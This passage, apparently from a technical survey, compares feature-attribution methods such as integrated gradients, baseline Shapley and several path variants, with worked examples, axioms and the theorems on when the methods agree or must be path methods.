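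Completeness and dummy hold on any path, so they survive, but linearity generally does not. Take the models F = x₁x₂ + x₁ and G = 2x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). In the simplest version of the method, the feature with the smaller derivative moves first:

| Model | Derivatives at (0, 0) | Moves first | x₁ receives | x₂ receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = x₁x₂ + x₁ | 1 and 0 | x₂ | 2 | 0 |
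| G = 2x₂ | 0 and 2 | x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| F + G | 1 and 2 | x₁ | 1 | 3 |

Linearity would require 2 and 2 in the last row. On a fixed path, the integral for F + G is always the sum of the integrals for F and G. Here F has one path and G another, and the path for F + G need not match both. The same problem arises for almost any rule that chooses the path from the model's gradients. For example, a bank that averages two models' outputs could not explain the result by averaging the two explanations.

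### New weights on the straight line

Two methods from 2026 keep the straight line but change how much each part of it counts. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, pick a random baseline on the line between x′ and x, compute integrated gradients from there, and average over all such baselines. A point near the input lies on almost all of these shorter paths, and a point near x′ on very few. If the baselines are spread evenly, the average is

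(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ t × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

This is the formula for integrated gradients with an extra factor of t. The attributions from each baseline b sum to F(x) − F(b), so their averages sum to F(x) minus the average output along the line, rather than F(x) − F(x′). For F = x₁x₂ + x₁² at x = (2, 3), with x′ = (0, 0), the output along the line is 10t², which averages 10/3. Path-sampled IG gives 14/3 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, for a total of 20/3, while the output rises by 10 between x′ and x.

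Kamalov and colleagues proved that their method reduces the variance of the attributions to a third if the gradient contains independent random noise at every point. But the method also shrinks the attributions. For a linear model it halves them, and halving the results of integrated gradients would reduce the variance to a quarter. Relative to the size of the attributions, the noise is therefore about 15 per cent greater than with integrated gradients. In the example with x₁x₂ + x₁², the attributions shrink only to two-thirds, so the relative noise falls by about 13 per cent.

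Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide each small change in the output among all features with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i. The weights sum to 1, so completeness survives. A small τ gives nearly everything to the features with the steepest derivatives, and a large τ spreads the credit almost evenly. The researchers recommend τ = 3.

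The dummy axiom fails because no weight is zero. For the model F = x₁ with a second feature that the model ignores, τ = 3 gives the ignored feature 42 per cent of the change in output. Linearity also fails, because doubling the model more than doubles the attribution to x₁. If x₁ goes from 0 to 1, it receives 0.58 for F = x₁ but 1.58 for F = 2x₁.

The table shows which of four axioms each method satisfies. All of the methods also satisfy a fifth, implementation invariance, because they use only the model's outputs and derivatives. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients itself as satisfying all five.

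| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blur IG and Spectral IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causal IG | Yes | Yes, with the same graph and second model | No | Only for features with the same causal role |
| Expected gradients | Relative to the average baseline output | Yes | Yes | Only if the features are exchangeable in the baselines |
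| Reveal-IG | For the average output | Yes, if the path is fixed in advance | Yes | Only if the features have the same distributions |
| Guided IG | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if tied features move together |
| Path-sampled IG | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-regularized IG | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Are cleaner maps more accurate?

Defenders of the straight path can reply that a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. If a network responds to scattered pixels, an accurate map of its behaviour will look speckled.

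In entropy-regularized IG, for example, Myana and colleagues found that noise in the maps kept falling as τ increased. But with a very large τ, every pixel gets the same share, so the map has neither noise nor information. The researchers warn that low noise doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

Tests of stability have a similar weakness. They measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, so a map that never changes gets a perfect score. On one network, entropy-regularized IG was over 100 times as stable as the next best method by a measure that doesn't adjust for the overall size of the attributions. With that adjustment, it was about 12 times as stable on the same network and only 1.4 times as stable on another.

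Two other benchmarks have different limits:

- *Restoring and removing pixels* depends on what replaces the missing ones. The Reveal-IG study replaced them with blurred pixels, which may favour Blur IG, since its path also runs through blurred pictures. When the researchers ranked pixels by the size of their attributions, Blur IG narrowly came first on one of the two networks.
- *Retraining* removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training data and trains a new network. Spectral IG did best on this test. But it shows whether those pixels carry information that the new network needs, and the original network may have relied on others.

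These tests often disagree. In the Reveal-IG study, Guided IG beat integrated gradients on every measure for pictures. In the tests by Myana and colleagues, Guided IG did worse than integrated gradients on all six networks at identifying pixels whose removal lowers the network's confidence. When Myana and colleagues changed their own method to account for the sign of each derivative, its maps overlapped better with the objects on every network, but did worse when pixels were restored or removed. No one knows the correct attribution for these networks, so the tests can't show which map is right.

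The defenders' other reply is that with each added setting, someone who wanted a feature to look important or unimportant could try more values until one gave that result. In the four-pixel example, changing ω moves the left pixel's share anywhere between 0.5 and 0.72. For F = x₁, entropy-regularized IG gives the ignored feature almost nothing at τ = 0.1 and nearly half at a very large τ.

But the straight path doesn't remove this freedom, because users still choose the baseline. The Spectral IG paper points out that no one derived the straight line from a guarantee of faithfulness. A reasonable safeguard is to fix the settings before looking at attributions and to base them on evidence from outside the model. A causal graph can meet this standard because biologists can test its links in experiments. The value τ = 3 is harder to defend because the researchers chose it partly for its results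 on the same kinds of test they used to evaluate the method.

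## Which models make the two methods agree

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give the same attributions for x₁x₂ + x₁², but different attributions for x₁²x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)³. The choice between the methods matters only for models on which they disagree, and a theorem from 2011 describes exactly which smooth models those are.

### Features that act separately

An additively separable function is a sum of functions of one variable each:

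F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Linear regression and additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature, have the form F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). By linearity, the attributions for F are the sums of the attributions for each fᵢ. Since fᵢ depends only on feature i, the other features get zero attribution from it, by dummy. By completeness, feature i then receives the whole change in fᵢ, which is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). For x₁³ − x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the attributions are 8 and −9.

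Sun and Sundararajan point out that only one attribution for a separable function satisfies these axioms. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy them, so the two methods agree on every separable function, however curved the individual fᵢ are. They can disagree only if features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

### Owen's multilinear extension

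The simplest interaction is a product, such as x₁x₂. Writing the Shapley value as an integral along a diagonal helps show why the methods agree on products. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) showed how to do this for any game with finitely many players.

In such a game, each player is either in the group or out of it. If 1 stands for in and 0 for out, each group is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and the game assigns a worth to each corner. Owen's multilinear extension fills in the rest of the cube:

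f(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) × (product of pᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − pⱼ for j not in S)

The sum covers all groups S. The function f is the only one that matches the game at the corners and is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed. If each player i joins independently with probability pᵢ, the two products give the probability that exactly the players in S join. So f is the average worth of the group that forms, and ∂f/∂pᵢ is player i's average marginal contribution to the others who join.

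On the diagonal of the cube, every player joins with the same probability t. The others who join are then exactly the members of S with probability t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − |S| − 1). Averaging this over t gives

∫₀¹ t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − |S| − 1) dt = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

which is the weight of S in the formula for the Shapley value. The Shapley value is therefore the integral of the gradient of f along the diagonal. This is the earlier argument about random arrival times, with t as the time.

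For a model, the corners of the cube are the hybrid inputs that baseline Shapley uses. Let G(p₁, …, pₙ) be the model's output when each feature i has moved a fraction pᵢ of the way from its baseline value to its input value. G equals f at every corner but can differ from it inside the cube. Integrated gradients integrates the gradient of G along the diagonal, scaling each feature's change by t. Baseline Shapley integrates the gradient of f along the same diagonal, giving each feature its input value with probability t and its baseline value otherwise.

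For x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the output is 12 at the corner where both features are present and 0 at the other three, so f = 12p₁p₂. G is 12p₁²p₂. At t = 1/2, baseline Shapley sets x₁ to 2 or 0 with equal probability, which makes x₁² equal 2 on average, while integrated gradients sets x₁ to 1, which makes x₁² equal 1. On the diagonal, the derivative with respect to p₁ is 12t for f and 24t² for G. Averaging these over t from 0 to 1 gives x₁ an attribution of 6 under baseline Shapley and 8 under integrated gradients. Splitting the features into many small steps moves the attribution from 6 to 8 because it removes the randomness in x₁.

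### Multilinear models

A multilinear function is a sum of products in which each variable appears to at most the first power, such as x₁x₂x₃ or 2x₁x₂ − x₃. If F is multilinear, then G is linear in each pᵢ separately. Only one such function can match the values at the corners, so G and f are equal and the two methods give the same attributions. Both methods are linear in F, so they also agree on any sum of a multilinear function and a separable one, such as x₁x₂ + x₁².

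Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its expenditure is the amount it buys, times the price in foreign currency, times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both give about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

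The agreement also saves computation. The general formula for baseline Shapley uses up to 2ⁿ model outputs, or about a million for 20 features. For a multilinear function, each partial derivative along the straight line is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1. Gaussian quadrature, a standard numerical method, integrates such a polynomial exactly from n/2 points, so 10 gradients are enough for 20 features.

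Even when the methods agree, the answer depends on how the user writes the function. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on two kinds of ads:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on search ads | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per search click | $1 | $2 |
| Clicks on website ads | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cost per website click | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Total spending | $101 | $400 |

Both prices have doubled, but the average cost per click has fallen from about 50 cents to 4 cents because most clicks now come from the cheaper ads. If the advertiser calculates spending as total clicks times average cost, both methods attribute about −$2,397 to the cost per click. If the advertiser calculates spending separately for the two kinds of ads, both methods attribute $150.50 to the higher prices. Sun and Sundararajan consider the separate calculation more meaningful.

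### Two triangles

For two features, the formula for the difference between the methods uses the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, the rate at which the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ increases. This derivative measures how strongly the features interact at each point, and is zero everywhere if the function is separable.

Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (a, b), with a and b positive. The diagonal divides the rectangle between them into two triangles. On every route considered here, x₁ rises from 0 to a, but it does so at different values of x₂:

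- If x₁ changes first, it moves along the bottom edge, where x₂ = 0.
- If x₂ changes first, x₁ moves along the top edge, where x₂ = b.
- In integrated gradients, both change together along the diagonal.

Now compare the slopes ∂F/∂x₁ at the same value of x₁. The slope on the top edge minus the slope on the diagonal is the integral of the mixed derivative over the vertical segment between them. Adding up these differences for all x₁ from 0 to a gives the integral of the mixed derivative over the upper triangle. Call this integral U, and call the integral over the lower triangle L. Then

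(share of x₁ if x₂ changes first) − (integrated gradients for x₁) = U

(integrated gradients for x₁) − (share of x₁ if x₁ changes first) = L

Both equations are cases of Green's theorem, which relates an integral around the edge of a region to an integral over its interior. Baseline Shapley averages the two orders, so

(baseline Shapley for x₁) − (integrated gradients for x₁) = ½ (U − L)

By completeness, the difference for x₂ has the same size and the opposite sign.

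For x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), the mixed derivative is 2x₁. Its integral is 4 over the upper triangle and 8 over the lower one, where x₁ tends to be larger. Half the difference is (4 − 8)/2 = −2, so baseline Shapley attributes 6 to x₁, while integrated gradients attributes 8.

If the mixed derivative is constant, U and L are equal because the triangles have the same area. For x₁x₂ + x₁² between (0, 0) and (2, 3), the mixed derivative is 1, and the share of x₁ on any monotone path is 4 plus the area under the path. The area under the diagonal is 3, so the share is 7. The area under the curve (2t, 3t²) is 2, so the share is 6. Any monotone path that divides the rectangle between the two points into equal areas also gives 7, so the agreement between the two methods isn't evidence for the straight path in particular.

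Sun and Sundararajan proved more generally that, for multilinear functions with any number of features, every monotone path method gives the same attributions as some weighted average over orderings. For example, the curve (2t, 3t²) matches an average with weight 2/3 on changing x₁ first and 1/3 on changing x₂ first. They found this surprising because a path method generally depends on the function's values at infinitely many points, while an average over orderings uses only its values at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input.

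When the mixed derivative is itself a linear function, the formula becomes

½ (U − L) = (ab/12) × [ b × ∂³F/∂x₁∂x₂² − a × ∂³F/∂x₁²∂x₂ ]

For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), both third derivatives are 6, so the difference is (5/12) × (6 − 30) = −10, which is the gap between 170 and 180. For other smooth functions, the formula is a good approximation when a and b are small. Making a and b ten times smaller makes the difference between the methods about 1,000 times smaller, while the attributions usually become only about ten times smaller.

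### When the methods always agree

Sun and Sundararajan proved that baseline Shapley and integrated gradients coincide for every pair of baseline and input if and only if F is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. They also give a test for whether a function has this form:

∂³F/∂xᵢ²∂xⱼ = 0 for every two different features i and j

The functions x₁⁵, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ pass the test, and x₁²x₂ fails it.

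Owen's extension and the argument for separable functions prove one direction of the theorem. For the other direction, suppose the methods agree for every baseline and input. If all but two features are fixed, the triangle formula implies that the mixed derivative has the same integral over both triangles in every rectangle.

Sun and Sundararajan cut a rectangle into four equal quarters. The diagonal runs through the lower-left and upper-right quarters and cuts each into two triangles with equal integrals. Subtracting these triangles from the two halves of the full rectangle, which also have equal integrals, leaves the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so their integrals must be equal too. Repeating the argument along a chain of small rectangles running down and to the right shows that the integral is the same over each. Shrinking the rectangles then shows that the mixed derivative is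 the same at any two points if one is below and to the right of the other. For any two points, there is a third below and to the right of both, so the mixed derivative is constant, as the test requires.

The theorem shows when proportionality and demand monotonicity begin to conflict. A model that depends only on a weighted sum of its features, with at least two nonzero weights, passes the test only if it is a quadratic, linear or constant function of that sum. This is why both methods charged the smallest of three users 13 when the cost was the square of the total quantity. With a cube, only integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, and baseline Shapley is ruled out.

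### Dividing a product by its exponents

Polynomials show how the methods divide an interaction. With a baseline of zeros, take a single term such as x₁²x₂, where the exponents are 2 and 1. In general, let mᵢ be the exponent of xᵢ and M the sum of all the exponents. The partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is mᵢ times the term, divided by xᵢ. At the point tx on the straight line, it is t^(M − 1) times its value at x. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ and averages over t, and since t^(M − 1) averages 1/M, feature i receives

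(mᵢ / M) × (the term's value at x)

So integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to the exponents. Under baseline Shapley, the term stays at zero until the last of its variables has switched on. Each variable is equally likely to be last, so all the variables in the term receive equal shares. These two rules explain the results for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1):

| Term | Value | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
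|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 and 0 | 125 and 0 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 and 25 | 37.5 and 37.5 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 and 10 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Sum | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, use a more extreme example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2). Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of the output, and integrated gradients gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. They call the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect, given what we know about the function. Raising x₂ by 1 per cent raises the output by 1 per cent, while raising x₁ by 1 per cent raises it by 170 per cent.

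The equal split is easier to defend if we want to know what would happen without a feature, since setting either feature to zero makes the output zero. The methods also agree on an equal split if the model takes the power of x₁ as its input instead of x₁, just as they do for x₁²x₂ when the input is x₁².

The rule for baseline Shapley extends beyond polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a pure interaction of a group of features as a function that depends on all of them and is zero whenever any one of them is at its baseline value. They prove that every function can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a constant and pure interactions, counting functions of a single feature as interactions of a group of one. For example, with a baseline of zeros, x₁² + sin x₂ + x₁x₂² has one part for x₁, one for x₂ and one for the pair. Baseline Shapley divides every pure interaction equally among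 its features. So the methods can differ only in how they divide interactions between two or more features, and the division by integrated gradients depends on the form of each interaction.

### Agreement by accident

The theorem requires the methods to agree for every baseline and input, because they can agree for a single pair by coincidence. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (2, 2) with baseline (0, 0), both methods give each feature 32 because the features are interchangeable.

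A function can even pass for every input while the baseline stays fixed. With a baseline of zeros, both methods divide x₁²x₂² equally, because the exponents are equal, but the function fails the test with third derivatives. The disagreement appears with a different baseline, such as (1, 0). Measured from there, with u = x₁ − 1, the function is

(1 + u)²x₂² = x₂² + 2ux₂² + u²x₂²

The two methods disagree on x₁²x₂² when the baseline is (1, 0). At the input (2, 1), integrated gradients gives about 1.17 to x₁ and 2.83 to x₂, while baseline Shapley gives 1.5 and 2.5. The difference comes from the term 2(x₁ − 1)x₂² in the function's expansion around the baseline, because its two factors have unequal exponents. In cost sharing, the baseline is always zero, and both methods split the value of x₁²x₂² equally, so this function would be a counterexample to the theorem. Sun and Sundararajan note that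 their proof relies on being able to choose any baseline.

In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) found a large family of models on which the two methods happen to agree. (Owen here is the statistician Art Owen, not Guillermo Owen, who introduced the multilinear extension.) If each feature is rescaled to go from 0 to 1 and the model is a product that applies the same function h to each feature, such as h(z₁)h(z₂), both methods give the features equal shares. By linearity, they also agree on sums of such products, even if h differs from one product to the next, as in z₁z₂ + exp(z₁)exp(z₂) + cos(z₁)cos(z₂).

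Hama and colleagues acknowledge that these interactions are quite special, since swapping their features changes nothing. The agreement also depends on the input. For exp(x₁ + x₂) with a zero baseline, the methods agree at (1, 1). At (2, 1), integrated gradients attributes 12.7 to x₁ and 6.4 to x₂, while baseline Shapley attributes 11.9 and 7.2.

Hama and colleagues also used approximate agreement to speed up cohort Shapley, which explains a prediction using only a table of data and predictions. The worth of a set of features is the average prediction for the examples that resemble the example being explained in all of those features. Calculating the Shapley value exactly takes too long with many features, so they gradually reduced the weight of dissimilar examples and applied integrated gradients to the weighted average.

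This average is one multilinear function divided by another, so it is nearly multilinear wherever the denominator is nearly constant. They proved that this holds over almost the whole cube if the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples. But in that part of the cube the dissimilar examples have almost no weight, so the average has nearly reached its final value. Most of the change that the two methods divide among the features therefore happens in the small part that the proof doesn't cover.

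Their experiments are better evidence. On particle-physics data with 16 features, the fast method ranked features almost as well as exact cohort Shapley. On a chemistry problem with 1,024 features, where the exact calculation is impossible, the fast method did much better than random sampling.

### Sigmoid, ReLU and attention

Most neural networks fail the test. A sigmoid function, such as the S-shaped curve in logistic regression, is not quadratic, so the methods disagree whenever it combines two or more features. The size of the disagreement depends on how far the input is from the baseline. In the earlier loan example, the probability of repayment was 1/(1 + e^−(x₁ − x₂)), where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, and the baseline was (0, 0):

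| Income and debt | Change in probability | Income, integrated gradients | Income, baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| (5, 3) | 0.381 | 0.952 | 0.663 |

The methods differ by about 1 per cent for the small change, but for the large one, integrated gradients attributes over 40 per cent more to income than baseline Shapley does.

A user of logistic regression can avoid this disagreement by explaining the score x₁ − x₂ instead of the probability. The score is separable, so both methods give 5 to income and −3 to debt. This doesn't work for a network with sigmoids in its hidden layers, because the features interact before the final score.

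Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the rule for exponents to networks with smooth components by writing the network as a Taylor series, a polynomial with infinitely many terms. They argue that how a method divides single terms determines its attributions for every such network, if the method is linear and its attributions for longer and longer polynomials converge to those for the network. However, they assume that the series converges over the whole box between baseline and input, and for some smooth networks it doesn't. For example, the series for the sigmoid around 0 converges only between −π and π, so it fails at income 5 and debt 0, one of the corners that baseline Shapley needs. The triangle formula doesn't have this limitation.

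For networks made of ReLUs, the third derivatives in the test are zero wherever they exist, because the network is linear between its kinks. If no kink crosses the box between baseline and input, the methods agree. Otherwise the kinks can cause a disagreement that the test does not detect. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (2, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 4/3 of this increase to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, while baseline Shapley attributes 3/2 and 1/2.

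The triangle argument still works if it includes the kink, which is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The slope in x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 there, so each vertical segment that crosses the line adds 1. The kink lies above the diagonal for x₁ between 0 and 2/3 and below it between 2/3 and 1. So U = 2/3, L = 1/3, and half their difference is 1/6, which is the gap between 3/2 and 4/3.

The same calculation explains the large disagreement over the bicycle workshop, where the output was min(x₁, x₂). With four frames and three pairs of wheels, the whole kink lies above the diagonal, so U = 3 and L = 0. Baseline Shapley therefore attributes 1.5 more to frames than integrated gradients does. With one frame and three pairs of wheels, the whole kink lies below the diagonal, so the difference changes sign.

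Attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different tokens, multiplies quantities that come from the same token. The model computes a query from the token at the current position, and a key and a value from each token it can attend to. The match between query and key determines how much of the value to use. In a simplified version, the contribution is query times key times value, each proportional to its token's numbers, and the baseline is zero. The current token enters the product once, through the query, and the other token enters twice, through the key and the value. By the rule for exponents, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to the current token and 2/3 to the other one. Baseline Shapley gives each 1/2 because it switches whole tokens on and off.

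Real attention also passes the matches through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. When there are two tokens to attend to, each weight is a sigmoid of the difference between the two matches, so this step adds the same kind of disagreement between the methods as logistic regression does.

The two methods can give similar attributions even when a model fails the test. For example, many of the models in the OperatorSHAP experiments were nearly separable, so the methods gave similar results. If there are only a few features or patches of pixels, a user can calculate both attributions and see whether the choice of method matters.

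## Whether the axioms force a path method

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both follow paths from the baseline to the input. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. If so, choosing a method that satisfies these axioms would mean choosing paths. The claim has to allow for averages of paths, because baseline Shapley averages over several paths and satisfies all four axioms.

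Sundararajan and colleagues cited a cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman instead of proving the claim themselves. They argued that cost sharing is the same problem as attribution with a baseline of zeros.

### Friedman's theorem

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that a cost-sharing rule satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The average may run over infinitely many paths. Their probabilities can depend on the quantities demanded, but not on the cost function. The theorem has three conditions:

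- The cost function is continuously differentiable, is zero when there is no demand, and never falls when a demand rises.
- The baseline is zero.
- No user's share of the cost is negative.

The simplest case shows where the paths come from. Suppose there are two goods and users demand one unit of each, so only the four costs C(0, 0), C(1, 0), C(0, 1) and C(1, 1) matter. Linearity makes each share a weighted sum of these costs. By dummy, good 1's share can depend only on the increases that good 1 causes. If good 1 causes the same increases in two cost functions, it has no effect on their difference, so it must pay the same under both. The shares therefore have the form

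share of good 1 = p × [C(1, 0) − C(0, 0)] + q × [C(1, 1) − C(0, 1)]

share of good 2 = r × [C(0, 1) − C(0, 0)] + s × [C(1, 1) − C(1, 0)]

By completeness, the two shares add up to C(1, 1) − C(0, 0) whatever the costs are. The C(1, 0) terms must therefore cancel, so p = s, and the C(0, 1) terms must cancel, so q = r. The weight on C(1, 1) must be 1, so q + s = 1. The rule therefore puts weight p on the path that adds good 1 first and weight 1 − p on the path that adds good 2 first.

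So far p could be any number. But suppose one unit of either good is enough to incur the full cost of 1. Then good 1's share is p and good 2's is 1 − p. Since neither share can be negative, p lies between 0 and 1, and the rule is a weighted average of the two paths.

*Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) studies the general case of goods that come in whole units. The possible quantities form a grid, and each edge of the grid adds one unit of one good. The same reasoning gives every edge a weight. At each point between the start and the end, the incoming weights must have the same total as the outgoing weights. Moulin and Vohra describe the weights as a flow of one unit through a network. If no weight is negative, the flow splits into paths from zero to the quantities demanded, and the amount that flows along each path is its probability. Every other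 rule is therefore an average of single-path rules, which are the extreme points of the set because they are not themselves averages of other rules.

Their result also shows that the dummy axiom makes users pay for the steps that raise their own quantities. Without it, an additive rule can still follow a path, but it may charge one user for a cost increase that another user's demand caused. For example, a rule that always splits the cost equally is additive, but it charges users whose demands cost nothing.

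### A path with a loop

In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that neural networks do not meet the conditions of Friedman's theorem:

| | Friedman's theorem | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Output as features rise | Never falls | Can fall |
| Smoothness | Continuously differentiable | Often has kinks |
| Baseline | Zero | Any input |
| Attributions | Never negative | Can be negative |

The last row is the biggest problem, because a method that can give negative attributions doesn't meet Friedman's third condition. Without that condition, the weights on the edges may be negative.

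For example, take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and a path that goes once around the unit square before it ends at the input:

| Leg | Output | x₁ receives | x₂ receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | rises to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | falls to 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
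| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | rises to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance also hold, because they hold on every path that doesn't depend on the model. But no average of monotone paths can give x₁ a negative attribution here. The partial derivatives of x₁x₂ are x₂ and x₁, which are never negative in the unit square, and neither feature decreases on a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The claim is therefore false if "path methods" means averages of monotone paths, as in Friedman's theorem.

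With two goods, this path corresponds to p = 2 and 1 − p = −1. It goes forwards along the bottom and right edges twice, and backwards along the top and left edges once. Each further loop moves another unit of attribution from x₁ to x₂, so a path with 1,000 loops attributes −1,000 to x₁ and 1,001 to x₂. The four axioms therefore do not limit the size of an attribution.

Lundstrom and colleagues used the shorter path on which sensitivity(a) failed, which runs from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). For the function x₁x₂, the attributions along this path are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

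The 2017 paper mentions monotone paths in its discussion but leaves the condition out of its formal definition, so path methods could be read to include paths with loops. On this reading, the loop is not a counterexample. But Friedman's theorem then no longer supports the claim, because it concerns only monotone paths.

Sun and Sundararajan had been more careful in 2011, writing only that they suspected a similar theorem would hold for attribution. But *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) still makes the stronger claim, citing Friedman as having proved that only the path method satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy.

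### Restoring positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the function never falls as features move from baseline to input. This restores the condition on cost shares for models where it makes sense, while still allowing negative attributions for others. They proved that, for continuously differentiable models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods.

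It is easy to check that averages of monotone paths satisfy the four axioms. The proof of the other direction turns the attribution problem into a cost-sharing problem:

1. Show that the model's behaviour outside the box between baseline and input doesn't matter. If two models agree inside the box, their difference is zero there, so neither the difference nor its negative ever falls. By non-decreasing positivity, neither can have a negative attribution. Each attribution of the difference is therefore zero, and the two models have the same attributions.
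2. Turn the model into a non-decreasing function with a baseline of zero, in the same way as Sundararajan and Najmi: shift and reverse the features, then add a steep linear function c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.
3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the sum. Non-decreasing positivity ensures that the method gives no negative shares for functions of this kind, so it is a cost-sharing rule and hence an average over monotone paths.
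4. Subtract the linear function. By dummy and completeness, its attribution to feature i is cᵢ times the feature's change. Every monotone path gives the same amount, so it cancels, and the average over paths also gives the original model's attributions.

The looping path fails at the third step. The function x₁x₂ is non-decreasing in each variable on the unit square, even without adding a linear function, but the path gives x₁ an attribution of −1.

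Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to networks that combine ReLU and max functions with analytic functions, which have a convergent Taylor series around every point. They showed that the kinks of such a network have zero volume, then approximated each partial derivative from below and from above with polynomials. By non-decreasing positivity, the network's attribution lies between the attributions of the two approximations. These two attributions approach the same value as the approximations improve, so the network's attributions come from the same average over paths as those of smooth models.

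This argument requires that the method defines an attribution for the network and that almost every path in the average spends zero total time on kinks. For max(x₁, x₂), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the theorem doesn't apply to integrated gradients in this case.

### Is the added axiom reasonable?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, defend the axiom by arguing that if no feature can lower the output by moving from its baseline value towards its input value, no feature should receive a negative attribution.

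Together with linearity and dummy, the axiom restricts the attributions of every smooth model, even though few real networks meet its condition over the whole box. Suppose F never falls as feature i rises, though it may fall as other features change. Adding a steep enough linear function of the other features makes the sum non-decreasing in every feature, and by linearity and dummy this doesn't change feature i's attribution. So if feature i rises from baseline to input, its attribution can't be negative.

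Now suppose that ∂F/∂xᵢ is at least m everywhere in the box. Then F − mxᵢ never falls as xᵢ rises, so feature i's attribution for F is at least m times its change. The same argument gives an upper limit:

(smallest slope) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aᵢ ≤ (largest slope) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so each attribution must too. The axiom therefore rules out attributions larger than any slope in the box could produce. This seems a modest requirement for a method meant to describe how the output changes between two inputs.

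Sun and Sundararajan had already used a version of the axiom for single features, which they called conditional nonnegativity. They proved that every attribution method for multilinear functions that satisfies it, additivity and a slightly stronger dummy axiom is a weighted average over orderings, with weights that may depend on the baseline and the input. So a correct version of the 2017 claim for multilinear functions, with positivity among its axioms, had been proved six years earlier.

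The axiom is less convincing for neurons inside a network. Conductance follows the neurons' activations, which can rise and then fall, and Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful. Suppose a network has a single input x, which goes from 0 to 1, and two neurons, a = x and b = 4x(1 − x), whose product is the output. The output starts and ends at 0, but rises to about 0.59 in between. The conductances are

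a: ∫₀¹ 4t(1 − t) dt = 2/3

b: ∫₀¹ t(4 − 8t) dt = −2/3

If we treat the neurons as the features, non-decreasing positivity requires both attributions to be zero, because the activations go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the product ab is zero everywhere on the line between these points. But the conductances describe something real, because on balance a raised the output while b was active, and b lowered it again by switching off.

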